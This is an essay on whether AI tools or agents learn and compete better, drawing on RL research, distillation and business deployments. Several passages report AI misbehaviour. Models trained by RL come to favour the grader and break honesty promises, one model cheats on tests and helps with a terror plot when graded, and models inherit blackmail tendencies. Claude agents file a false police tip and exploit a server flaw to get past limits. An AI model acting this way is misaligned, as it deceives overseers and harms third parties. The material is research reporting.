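Even with a good checker, someone still has to supply problems of the right difficulty. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a single language model writes its own small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check whether the puzzle is valid and the answer is right.

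The model gets a reward for correct answers when it solves puzzles. When it proposes them, its reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or 0 if the solver always fails. If two of eight attempts succeed, for example, the proposer gets 0.75. The model therefore learns to set puzzles that are hard but possible, much as self-play in Go provides an opponent of equal strength. Models trained this way improved at coding and mathematics, although they had practised only on their own puzzles.

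The "zero" again leaves out pretraining, and the interpreter determines results as the rules do in Go. Running a program shows what it outputs but not which programs are worth writing. The self-play method for software agents in the paper that discusses the Ultimatum game is closer to useful work because it starts from real software. One model inserts bugs into existing programs and then learns to repair them, with tests to check the repairs. People wrote the programs, so their choices still determine what the model practises on.

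### Learning what to look at

In most of these experiments, the model receives everything it needs in the prompt and acts only by writing. *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World* (Li, Wang and Vasconcelos, October 2026) is one of the strongest recent results with a published training method in which a model also has to gather information. The model started with a question about a scanned indoor scene and a single view of it. The model could move or turn a virtual camera, look at the new image, and repeat this until it was ready to answer.

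ACT3D first learned to imitate 5,712 successful examples produced by GPT-5.4, then trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on 51,543 questions. The RL training did not specify which views it should visit. The finished model averaged 53.2% on six benchmarks, one point above Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. It beat its base model by only 0.6% on questions it could answer from the first view, but by 16.3% on those that required a lot of exploring.

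Some of that improvement came from copying GPT-5.4. On four benchmarks unlike its training data, RL improved the model's performance by an average of 5.9% over copying alone. The reward also directly encouraged looking around. A correct answer earned a larger bonus if the model had taken more views, up to a limit, and the full bonus if the relevant object had come into sight, however few views that took. Even so, the trained model is close to the system Gwern described in 2016, which answers questions better because it has learned to choose what to look at.

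A scanned room always gives the same view from the same place, and exploring it harms nobody, but in ordinary work the outcomes have to come from real users. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the behaviour of programmers at Tencent Cloud to improve a model that suggests the next piece of code. After a programmer has accepted a suggestion, edited it or written something else, and then moved on, the system trains the model to suggest the resulting code in the same situation. Programmers accepted 25.7% of suggestions before this training and 35.7% afterwards.

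Echo gets the corrected code from each outcome, much as DAgger gets the expert's action. This gives it much more information than a pass-or-fail reward would. The programmers check the model's suggestions as part of their normal work and decide which ones go into the program. The model is therefore a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but one that learns from outcomes.

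## Must the system that learns also be the one that acts?

With Echo, programmers act and the system learns from what they do. A developer can split the work this way because "agency" covers at least four abilities, and a system can have some of them without the rest.

### Four kinds of agency

Choosing which data to learn from is the mildest form of action. Active learning depends on it. Binary search, for example, works only if the learner uses each result to choose the next test. But the learner only has to choose the test, and someone else can carry it out. In Google's project on problem advertisements, the system picked the ads that were hardest to classify and human experts labelled them.

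A system can also act during training, in a simulator or other sandbox where its mistakes do no harm. Most of the evidence that acting improves learning comes from systems trained this way. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, the DAgger racing program drove its own laps, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. All three needed data on the results of their own choices, but only until training ended. Developers can then freeze the network and use it only to answer questions, as DeepMind did when it tested its Go networks on professional games.

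There is less evidence for letting a system keep acting in the real world after its release. Sutton and Javed argue that every simulator is too simple, so a system has to keep learning from real experience. This is a good reason to keep collecting real data, but people or other machines could collect it. For example, technicians could have run the robot scientist's yeast experiments in place of its robots, though more slowly.

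Finally, a system might keep its goals across tasks, for example by pursuing a company's profits for months through thousands of separate jobs. None of the experiments on learning required this. AlphaGo Zero started each game afresh, and RL on a language model usually scores each problem separately. Silver and Sutton's agents, so far only a proposal, would learn from one continuous stream of experience over years and might need something like lasting goals.

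### Learning from a fleet

Self-driving cars show how learning can be separated from acting in practice. In a 2016 online discussion of Gwern's essay, one reader argued that most learning would happen in batches, before a product reaches its users. The largest public datasets for machine translation then had two or three million sentences, and Google's own were at least a hundred times larger. No translation app would get that much text from one person's phone. Similarly, Tesla could pool the recordings from all its cars, train new software on them, and test each version against the last before releasing it.

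Pooling data helps most with rare events. Suppose an average car encounters a certain dangerous situation once every ten years. A car that learned only from its own driving would have about one example after a decade, however quickly it learned. A fleet of 100,000 cars would record about 27 examples a day.

Gwern replied that Tesla was a poor counterexample because its cars were already agents. A fair comparison would need a company that used neither real cars nor simulators to gather experience, but nobody would try to develop a self-driving car that way. He also thought most of Tesla's recordings were useless, because a few hours of video can teach a network to follow a lane and another million hours on the motorway add almost nothing. Developers need the strange cases that cause accidents, and Google's team was already simulating those.

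The reader answered that the cars didn't learn while they drove. The data a car records in the morning should make little difference to how it drives that evening, and engineers can test software more reliably if it changes only between releases.

They were both right, but about different kinds of agency. The data came from machines acting in the world, as Gwern said, but the learning happened elsewhere, and engineers could check the results before any car used them.

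A learner that has to wait for each batch of data learns less from each test, but the bolt example suggests that a few batches keep most of the benefit of choosing tests one at a time. Testing one bolt at a time, engineers need ten tests to find the cut-off to within 0.001. If they have to order tests nine at a time, they can space each set evenly across the remaining range, which shrinks the range to a tenth. Three batches are then enough, or 27 tests. With a single batch, they would need about 1,000.

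In Zanette's example of a hidden direction, two batches of trials are enough. The first contains every trial except the last, because these can be chosen without seeing any results. The learner then uses their results to choose the last trial.

Learning from a fleet with regular software updates is closer to online RL than to learning from one fixed record, because each batch of data comes from a recent version of the software and includes that version's mistakes.

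### Copying what an agent has learned

Distillation separates learning from acting more completely, because one model learns only from another's outputs. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues compared distillation with RL on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. They trained one copy by RL for more than 10,000 steps and fine-tuned another, without RL, on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by DeepSeek's own models.

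| Test | Trained by RL | Trained by distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The passive copy did better on every test. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts at each problem, while the models they tested after ordinary RL did not. So the distilled model seems to have learned solutions that its base model could hardly ever produce.

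But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned through RL, and with 671 billion parameters it was about 20 times the size of its student. The comparison suggests that a small model may learn more from a strong agent's records than from its own attempts, but it leaves open whether the strong agent could have done without acting. Guo and colleagues thought that surpassing the best existing models might still take stronger base models and more RL. They also reported that RL improved the distilled models further, so these models could still learn things by acting that they hadn't learned from the records.

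Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had earlier based his picture of advanced AI on this kind of separation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, such as translating, designing or planning, without any single agent that pursues goals of its own. He thought that people who imagine superintelligence as an agent confuse learning with competence. Developers can train software in one place and run it in another, whereas an animal has to learn through its own life. He used self-driving cars to show how developers can pool experience and share the work of learning.

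Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and wrote that language models showed that "systems can learn without striving and acting". Because these models had learned broad knowledge from text, he thought developers would need RL only to add particular skills, which seemed less dangerous to him than teaching a system everything through RL. But he conceded that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had expected. He wrote this before reasoning models, and developers have since used far more RL than GPT-4 received.

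Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) questioned Drexler's picture on the grounds that people and animals constantly decide where to look, what to read and whom to ask. AI systems had managed without doing this in an agentic way, but the review suggested that systems that could do it might eventually outperform the rest. ACT3D, the model that learned to move a camera around a scanned room, is some evidence for this, since it improved most on questions that required exploring. But it moves the camera only to answer the question it is given, so it would still count as one of Drexler's services.

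### The learner's own mistakes

The tandem experiment with Atari games showed that a record may contain little information about the mistakes a system that copies it will make. One remedy is a record in which someone else makes mistakes and recovers from them.

Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, tested this with routes across a 20-by-20 grid. A route earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 20 for each step onto a hazardous square and 1 for any other step. They created records of an expert who avoided the hazards, and of a novice who ignored them, with an expert taking over after two hazardous steps in a row. They then trained Transformers to predict one kind of record or the other, without having the Transformers explore the grid themselves.

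When a test began on a hazardous square, networks shown only the expert failed to produce valid routes. Networks shown the novice and the corrections found valid routes in some tests and the best route in a smaller number, so they had learned something about recovery without making a mistake themselves.

They had also learned the novice's bad habits. When the direct path crossed a hazard, they generally walked into it, whereas networks trained on the expert avoided it. Labels showing who was acting helped a great deal. When only 500 of 100,000 records were expert-only, a network trained with labels and given the expert label found the best route about 30% of the time, while a network trained without labels almost never did. But if every training record had a label, the network failed when the label was missing from the test. Labelling only some of the records reduced this problem.

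This weakens the objection to passive learning, but the task was simple and the novice made only one kind of mistake. A record of other people's errors helps a learner to the extent that the learner would make similar errors, and the passive Atari agents did not make errors similar to the ones in their data.

### Advice that changes what it predicts

A tool's own advice can make its data out of date. Partly for this reason, Gwern suggests that Google Maps might be a "secret agent".

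Suppose 2,500 drivers cross a city every morning. The motorway takes 20 minutes plus a minute for every 100 cars on it, and a side road takes 30 minutes plus a minute for every 50 cars. Usually 2,300 take the motorway, which takes 43 minutes, and 200 take the side road, which takes 34. A program that has learned from years of such mornings will correctly report that the side road is nine minutes faster. But if 1,000 drivers switch because of that report, the side road will become the slower route, at 54 minutes to the motorway's 33.

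The old records contain no mornings with 1,200 cars on the side road, so the program needs data from after its own release. It can get this data while people still do all the driving. By Karnofsky's definition it is still a tool, since any driver can ignore its advice. But that advice now affects its future data, much as an agent's actions do, and the more reliably drivers follow it, the less the program differs from an agent. Armstrong similarly describes consulting a tool often and always obeying it as an indirect way of making it an agent.

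A system in this position won't necessarily learn to steer traffic for its own benefit. David Krueger, then a PhD student working on the problem, argued in the comments on Slate Star Codex that developers can build "myopic" systems, which have no incentive to influence the world to get better data later. For example, Google could score a route program only on how well it predicts today's journey times, with no credit for making tomorrow's traffic easier to predict. If Google rewarded it instead for a year's total advertising revenue, any effect on drivers' habits that raised revenue would count as success. The program only displays routes in both cases, so what it learns to aim for depends on how it is trained.

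### Reward-seeking after training on outcomes

Karnofsky's proposal assumes that programmers can separate a calculation from what the system does with the result. A developer could train a model by RL in a sandbox, then remove its ability to act and sell it as a tool. But if RL has changed what the calculation optimizes, removing the ability to act won't change it back. The model might give whatever answers its training would have rewarded, even when others would be more accurate or useful.

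Drexler thought this worry confused being shaped by rewards with seeking them. In RL, a reward is a number that determines how a system's parameters change, and the system need not seek it. In 2023 he gave language models as a good example. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested the idea on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single RL run without safety training.

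It is hard to test whether a model tries to please its grader, the program that scores its answers, because such a model usually behaves just like one that does what its developers intend. The difference appears only when the model believes that the grader's preferences differ from the developers'. To create such beliefs, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only the preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so the models couldn't simply imitate the behaviour.

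If R is how often a model uses a certain style, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader likes it, users don't) − logit R(users like it, grader doesn't),

where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Other versions of the test replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method picked out the right one each time.

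Across 14 coding tests, o3 sided more with the grader as RL went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership. So RL hadn't simply made the model more responsive to any preference it had read about.

In another test, with higher stakes than a choice of coding style, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 between the two versions.

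These results count against Drexler's view, at least for coding tasks and models that have had no safety training. But the trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and it may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect, possibly because Olmo 3 had too little RL to develop it.

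### Why RL might spread a habit nobody rewarded

A checker that reads only final answers can't reward a model for thinking about the checker. RL can still make such thinking more common if it tends to occur in successful attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simple case, the average level of a trait z changes in proportion to

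Cov(r, z) = average of rz − (average of r)(average of z),

where r is the reward. Suppose two of a model's eight attempts are right, and the model considers what the checker will look for in both of those and in one of the six wrong ones. The covariance is 2/8 − (2/8)(3/8), or about 0.16. It is positive, so training will make the habit more common. In a small simulation, traits linked to reward spread and those linked to failure declined, though the reward didn't depend on them. A trait that never appeared in any attempt couldn't spread at all.

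In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues develop a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It expresses the pressures that change a trait as measurable quantities, so researchers can test competing explanations of why the trait spread. They checked it against several RL pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward.

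For example, suppose each type of task has its own trick, whose covariance with reward is 0.1 on that type and zero on the others. A general strategy, trying to work out what the grader will reward, has a covariance of only 0.01, but on every task. If a developer divides training equally among five types of task, each trick's average covariance is 0.02, so training reinforces it more than the general strategy. With 100 types, each trick's average falls to 0.001, while the general strategy's stays at 0.01. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in the tasks makes reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

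If this is right, training on more varied tasks, which is an obvious way to make RL teach broader skills, would also favour reward-seeking.

Developers may at least be able to predict how RL will change a model's behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts based on how common a behaviour is before RL and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. An equation of this kind, with one constant fitted to a single run, predicted gains in different parts of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. It also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would increase or decrease under different rewards.

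### How far the habit carries over

Seeking reward on coding tasks is much narrower than keeping a goal across all tasks. Redwood Research uses "motivation" for any pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a certain result. By that definition, a tendency to close every open bracket in code is a motivation, though it implies no long-term plan.

One experiment suggests that the habit can depend heavily on context. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. The model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on tests. It was no worse than the ordinary model on ethical questions unrelated to hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with the plot if the prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Such a model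 might seem safe when used as a tool in an ordinary conversation.

Good behavior learned through RL can also generalize. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports that OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues added a small share of training that rewarded traits such as honesty and fairness in realistic conversations. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking.

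Current models also differ widely in how often they cheat. The testing company Gray Swan gave them 25 scenarios in which they could get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating isn't always a sign of reward-seeking, since a model can learn a shortcut without reasoning about the grader. Still, the range suggests that the outcome of training depends heavily on its details.

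Distilling an agent into a tool wouldn't reliably remove the agent's bad habits. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied three traits of a version of Google's Gemini trained only on examples: expressing negative emotions, confusing dates, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher, the model that had written the examples, while the negative emotions depended less on it. For some small sets of prompts, using answers from a different teacher removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not. A student that has never acted or received a reward may therefore inherit tendencies its teacher acquired through RL.

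### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding the problem by building Scientist AI, a system that never learns to pursue outcomes. One part would produce theories that could explain the available data and estimate how probable each one is. Another would use those theories to answer questions, and would report its uncertainty when the theories give different answers. The correct probabilities would depend only on the data and the initial assumptions, so the system would get no extra reward for answers that please people.

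Scientist AI would also help to plan experiments, by working out which ones would best distinguish between competing theories. A standard way to score an experiment is by its expected information gain,

H(T | D) − average over o of H(T | D, o),

where H measures uncertainty in bits, T is the true theory, D is the existing data and o is a possible result.

Suppose the two switches match 90% of the time, and A is as likely to control B as B is to control A. Watching them again would give no information about which theory is right, because both predict the same results. Turning A on by hand would give about 0.15 bits on average, because B should then be on 90% of the time if A controls B, and 50% of the time if B controls A. The system can calculate this without touching either switch. It would recommend the experiment, and people would repeat it until one theory was clearly more likely.

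Scientist AI would thus choose its data, the mildest kind of agency, and leave the acting to others. It is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that such a system can match the best models trained by RL. Its safety would also depend on what people connect it to. If a drug company let an automated laboratory run every experiment Scientist AI recommended, without human review, the two together would be the agent in Gwern's argument.

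## Does better learning make agents win in the market?

A company using Scientist AI would have a reason to cut out human review, because approving each experiment takes time. Gwern thinks nearly everyone who uses a tool will face the same temptation. He argues that drivers want to be at their destination, and good directions are only a substitute. A trader would rather have a program that makes money than one that gives excellent advice about which stock to hold for the next few microseconds.

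His economic case has two more premises: people in the loop slow things down, and some users will choose agents whatever everyone else does. None of the three premises depends on learning.

### How much time human review costs

Gwern bases the point about speed on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes with several steps. Suppose human review takes up a fraction h of the total time, and engineers make everything else k times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

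1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

If a person's approval takes a fraction h of the time for each decision, making the rest k times faster can't speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/h, however large k is. For example, if approval takes half the time a trading program needs for each decision, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.8. Removing all the other delay only doubles the speed.

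As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. If an analysis and its review each take an hour, skipping the review halves the total time. Once the analysis takes only a minute, skipping the review cuts the total from 61 minutes to one. A firm might then choose an agent even if it is worse than the tool in other respects.

People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

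How much a delay for human approval matters depends on the work. The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi matches drivers with passengers every two seconds, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so nobody could approve each match. Alibaba's system for restocking warehouses works over days, so an hour's review would hardly slow it down. But the system covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, and even at a minute each, checking them all would take about 2,000 people a full working day.

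### One firm breaks ranks

Gwern calls a world that uses only tools a "highly unstable equilibrium". Suppose all trading firms agree to use only tools. If the advantage of secretly switching to an agent is greater than the extra cost, every firm has a reason to break the agreement, and firms that keep it lose business to the ones using agents. Gwern expects the same of armies, and thinks the Pentagon is gradually moving towards fully autonomous drones to stay ahead of Russia and China.

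A law can change this calculation. If regulators catch a firm with probability q and fine it F, breaking the agreement pays only when

a > c + qF.

Suppose an agent would bring in an extra $5 million a year and cost an extra $1 million to run, and regulators would catch one offender in ten each year. A fine of more than $40 million would then remove the incentive to use it. But a fine wouldn't deter a foreign army, or a firm that regulators can't reach. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to use them.

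One reader objected in 2016 that most of this reasoning applies equally to making AI safe. By that reasoning, careful developers should lose to careless ones, because building an AI is cheaper and faster without worrying about whether its values match ours. Yet people conclude only that safe AI may be hard to achieve in time, not that it is impossible.

Gwern replied that the two cases differ in how much performance the cautious side gives up. His superset proof also implies that the best unsafe AI is at least as capable as the best safe one, but the two could be equal. He knew of no good evidence that safety measures seriously reduce performance, and if they don't, a careless developer gains little by skipping them. He thought there was plenty of evidence that giving up agency does reduce performance, so a single defector would have a large and growing advantage over everyone who kept to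 tool AIs. He added that perhaps people would manage neither safe AI nor tool AI.

The reader answered with an analogy to nuclear weapons, which give a country immense power and which a few countries will always build. By similar reasoning, one of those countries should have taken over the world. The reader wrote that such arguments have some merit, but that someone has to estimate the size of the advantage and compare it with opposing forces, such as laws and the threat of retaliation by allied countries.

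Gwern's reply depends on the size of the agents' advantage too. Agents may learn only slightly better than tools where a fixed dataset has good coverage, or where a tool can learn from an agent's records. The defector would then gain mainly from speed and from not having to pay reviewers.

### What RL added at YouTube

Gwern's main commercial example is YouTube, which he says upgraded from predicting the next video a user would watch to choosing recommendations by RL. He cites a May 2019 talk in which the work's lead author called the change "The largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". The speaker said this was because a predictive system ignores the later effects of its recommendations, whereas the new one could lead users away from what they already knew.

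*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a more modest account of the published experiments. The RL system was one of many programs that nominated videos, and a separate model then ranked the nominations. Because every trial meant showing a video to a real person, YouTube's engineers trained the system almost entirely on logs of what earlier recommenders and others running at the same time had shown.

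Such logs are misleading because they contain more examples of whatever the old systems preferred. To correct for this, the engineers gave each logged result a weight of

π(a | s) / β(a | s),

where π is the probability that the new system would show video a to a user with history s, and β is the probability that the old systems would have shown it. If the old systems showed a video 1% of the time and the new one would show it 4% of the time, the result counts four times. The engineers capped the weights at about 20, since a few huge ones would make training unstable.

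They illustrated the problem with a simulation of ten videos worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old recommender showed the worst ones most often. Without the correction, the new system recommended the best video less than 5% of the time, no more often than the worst. With the correction, it learned to recommend the best one. But no weighting can help with a video that the old systems never showed.

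In live tests, the correction led users to open 0.53% more videos but made no significant difference to how long they watched. Training the system to nominate a good set of videos, instead of the single best one, then raised watch time by 0.85%. The engineers also added randomness to the recommendations for 5% of traffic and trained on the results. Of the three changes, this is the closest to the exploration in Gwern's argument, and it raised watch time by just 0.07%.

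These figures don't contradict the talk, because each test compared the system with its previous version, not with the predictive recommender it had replaced. But they don't show that RL succeeded by considering later effects, since the engineers never tested that separately. Training on logs is still common. For example, the RL recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) had no access to live users and learned only from logs of another system's choices.

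### When a learning advantage pays

Better learning helps a company win only if the gain exceeds what the company loses while gathering experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also reports both amounts for Meta's automatic bidding system, which bids in online auctions on behalf of advertisers. To get data for RL, Meta added random noise to the system's bids for two weeks on a fraction of its traffic, which lowered performance by about 0.5%. The improved system then performed 0.17% better in a test covering about 50 billion ad displays, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.30%.

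If Meta collected the data on a tenth of its traffic and lost 0.5% only on that tenth, the improvement would make up the loss in about four days. If it used all its traffic, that would take about six weeks. Either way, the exploration was worthwhile, but only because the noise was small and the starting policy already worked. Meta doesn't let poorly trained policies bid on live traffic, since even slightly bad bids can lose millions of dollars within hours. It trained the new policy offline, tested it in a simulator and changed only a couple of dozen numbers in the existing controller.

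That controller was already an agent before RL improved it, because it placed bids without asking anyone. Several other cases in the survey allow a rough comparison between improving an automatic system and improving on people:

| RL system | What it was compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, bidding for ads | An automatic controller | 0.17% better performance |
| DiDi, matching drivers and passengers | An automatic matcher | 1.3% higher driver income |
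| Tmall, marking down luxury goods | Prices set by people | Revenue per visitor of 0.22 against 0.16 (rescaled) |
| Budget hotels in Shanghai, setting discounts | Similar hotels without the system | 11.8% higher revenue per available room |

RL added little where the existing system was already automatic. Gains were larger in the other two comparisons, although the measures differ and the hotel trial covered only five hotels. Part of the benefit on Tmall, Alibaba's shopping site, may therefore come simply from automating the decision.

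The hotel system is the best evidence here for learning by acting. It updated its estimates daily from the bookings that followed its own discounts. One time in ten, it picked a discount at random from those within one step of the discount it currently estimated to be best. The hotels' gains grew during the trial.

To win in the market, a learning advantage also has to last. Rivals can train on a language model's answers to copy much of what it has learned, as DeepSeek did when it trained smaller models on the answers of its larger one. They can't easily copy a bidding system whose logs they never see, so private experience may protect a company for much longer. But that advantage belongs to whichever company has the most users, and YouTube or Meta could use the same logs to train a tool.

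### Do tools and agents compete at all?

Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents differ in specialisation and need not compete. He didn't claim that a world with only tools would get the same economic benefits, or that people must always stay in the loop. If, as he argued, most of a tool's or an agent's intelligence comes from pretraining, a company that sells legal answers and one that sells an agent for filing legal documents could build on the same model. Neither would then have an advantage in learning, and customers would choose between them according to the job.

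This is a strong objection to the argument that agents will win in the market because they learn better, though developers now put a much larger share of their compute into RL than Barak assumed. It is less convincing as a prediction about what companies will sell. One commenter replied that a model trained only to predict can very easily be turned into an agent, and that competition pushes people to do it. Even if Barak is right that agents and tools get their intelligence from the same source, agents could still take over much of the tools' market.

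Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report that a general agent offers nothing compelling that a broad set of AI services doesn't. If one service can design a product, another can plan its manufacture and a third can check the contracts, a customer already has the abilities that make a general agent attractive. The customer can also inspect and replace each service separately, so combining them in a single agent would add risk but nothing useful.

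A reader of Drexler's 2023 update objected that some people want more money and don't care how they get it. An agent that could find ways to earn money with almost no supervision would be enormously valuable to them, because a set of services can do the work of any business but somebody still has to decide which business to run.

Drexler could answer that choosing a business is just another service. But if the owner gives that service a bank account and a standing instruction to make money, the services together become a general agent. So the objection succeeds, at least for owners who don't want to make the decisions themselves. But it is about the value of delegation, and would hold even if the agent had learned everything from fixed text. Drexler conceded in 2023 that people would probably build general agents, even though he thought services had made them less valuable.

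Another reader pointed out that a system that keeps modifying itself would fail military and industrial buyers' acceptance tests, because the buyer couldn't be sure the delivered product was still the one that had passed. An agent with frozen software doesn't have this problem, so these buyers might prefer agents that act but have stopped learning. In that case, whether agents win in the market would have almost nothing to do with whether they learn better.

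### The cost of mistakes in the real world

An agent's mistakes can also harm people who never chose to use it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites, some run by US government agencies. This happened during evaluations and the company's internal use.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

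Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". In another case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool. It found a security flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation.

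Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and much less serious than that of the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, as The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports. These precautions leave a company with less information about how its agents behave on the real web. However, Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products, so the incidents restricted its testing without taking agents off the market.

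Learning by acting can cause delays even in a sandbox. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without properly doing the task. In April, it paused changes to its RL environments for about a month to review the environments. More than 10% of them had problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings or rewards that a model could exploit.

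One of the company's new safeguards may offer a way to keep people involved without having them check everything. A classifier monitors the model during evaluations. If it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to break out of the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The same approach could save much time in ordinary work. Suppose an agent takes one second per action and a person needs 100 seconds to check one. The average time per action is 101 seconds if the person checks every action, but only two seconds if they check just the 1% that a classifier flags. There is then much less reason, under Amdahl's law, to remove the person. But a harmful action that the classifier misses goes ahead without review.

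### What buyers have adopted so far

Gwern expected users to prefer agents systematically "unless they're considerably worse". Until recently, agents were considerably worse at most freelance work done on a computer. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

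An improvement of this size can make an agent worth using even if people still check everything. Suppose a project takes a freelancer ten hours, checking the agent's attempt takes one hour, and the freelancer starts again whenever the attempt isn't good enough. The average time per project is then

1 + (1 − p) × 10 hours,

where p is the agent's success rate. At 2.5% this comes to 10.75 hours, so the agent wastes time. At 41.3% it is about 6.9 hours, a saving of nearly a third. Dropping the check would save those 6.9 hours as well, because nobody would know which attempts to redo, but the client would receive substandard work more than half the time.

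The index measures what agents can do, so high scores don't show that companies use them. It also can't separate the effects of RL from those of better pretraining.

Some companies already let RL systems run whole operations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that by October 2025, an RL system was ordering stock for every product on Alibaba's Tmall. It had reduced the time goods spend in the warehouse by one to two days without causing more shortages. Alibaba retrains it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so it acts every day but learns in batches, like Tesla's fleet.

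Elsewhere, the law and the businesses that buy agents still limit what agents do. Neither Tmall nor the hotel chain could legally charge different customers different prices at the same time, which ruled out the quickest way to learn which prices work. The hotel chain's managers also wouldn't act on room allocations they couldn't explain, so its RL system set only an average discount, from a table the managers could read. A conventional program then worked out how many rooms to offer at each rate.

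The business cases suggest that companies adopt agents mainly to automate work rather than for better learning. Meta had automated its bidding before it used RL to improve the bids, and DiDi's matching was already automatic before RL made it slightly better. For office work, the evidence is less clear because the newest language models are both better at acting and more heavily trained on outcomes.

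A company could separate the value of acting from the value of better learning by selling four versions of a coding assistant. Two would use a model trained with RL, and two would use the same model without that training. In each pair, one version would make changes and the other would only suggest them. If customers paid much more for the versions that made changes, whichever model they used, that would show that customers value action. If they paid more for the RL-trained model than for the other when both only suggested changes, that would be evidence that they value better learning too.
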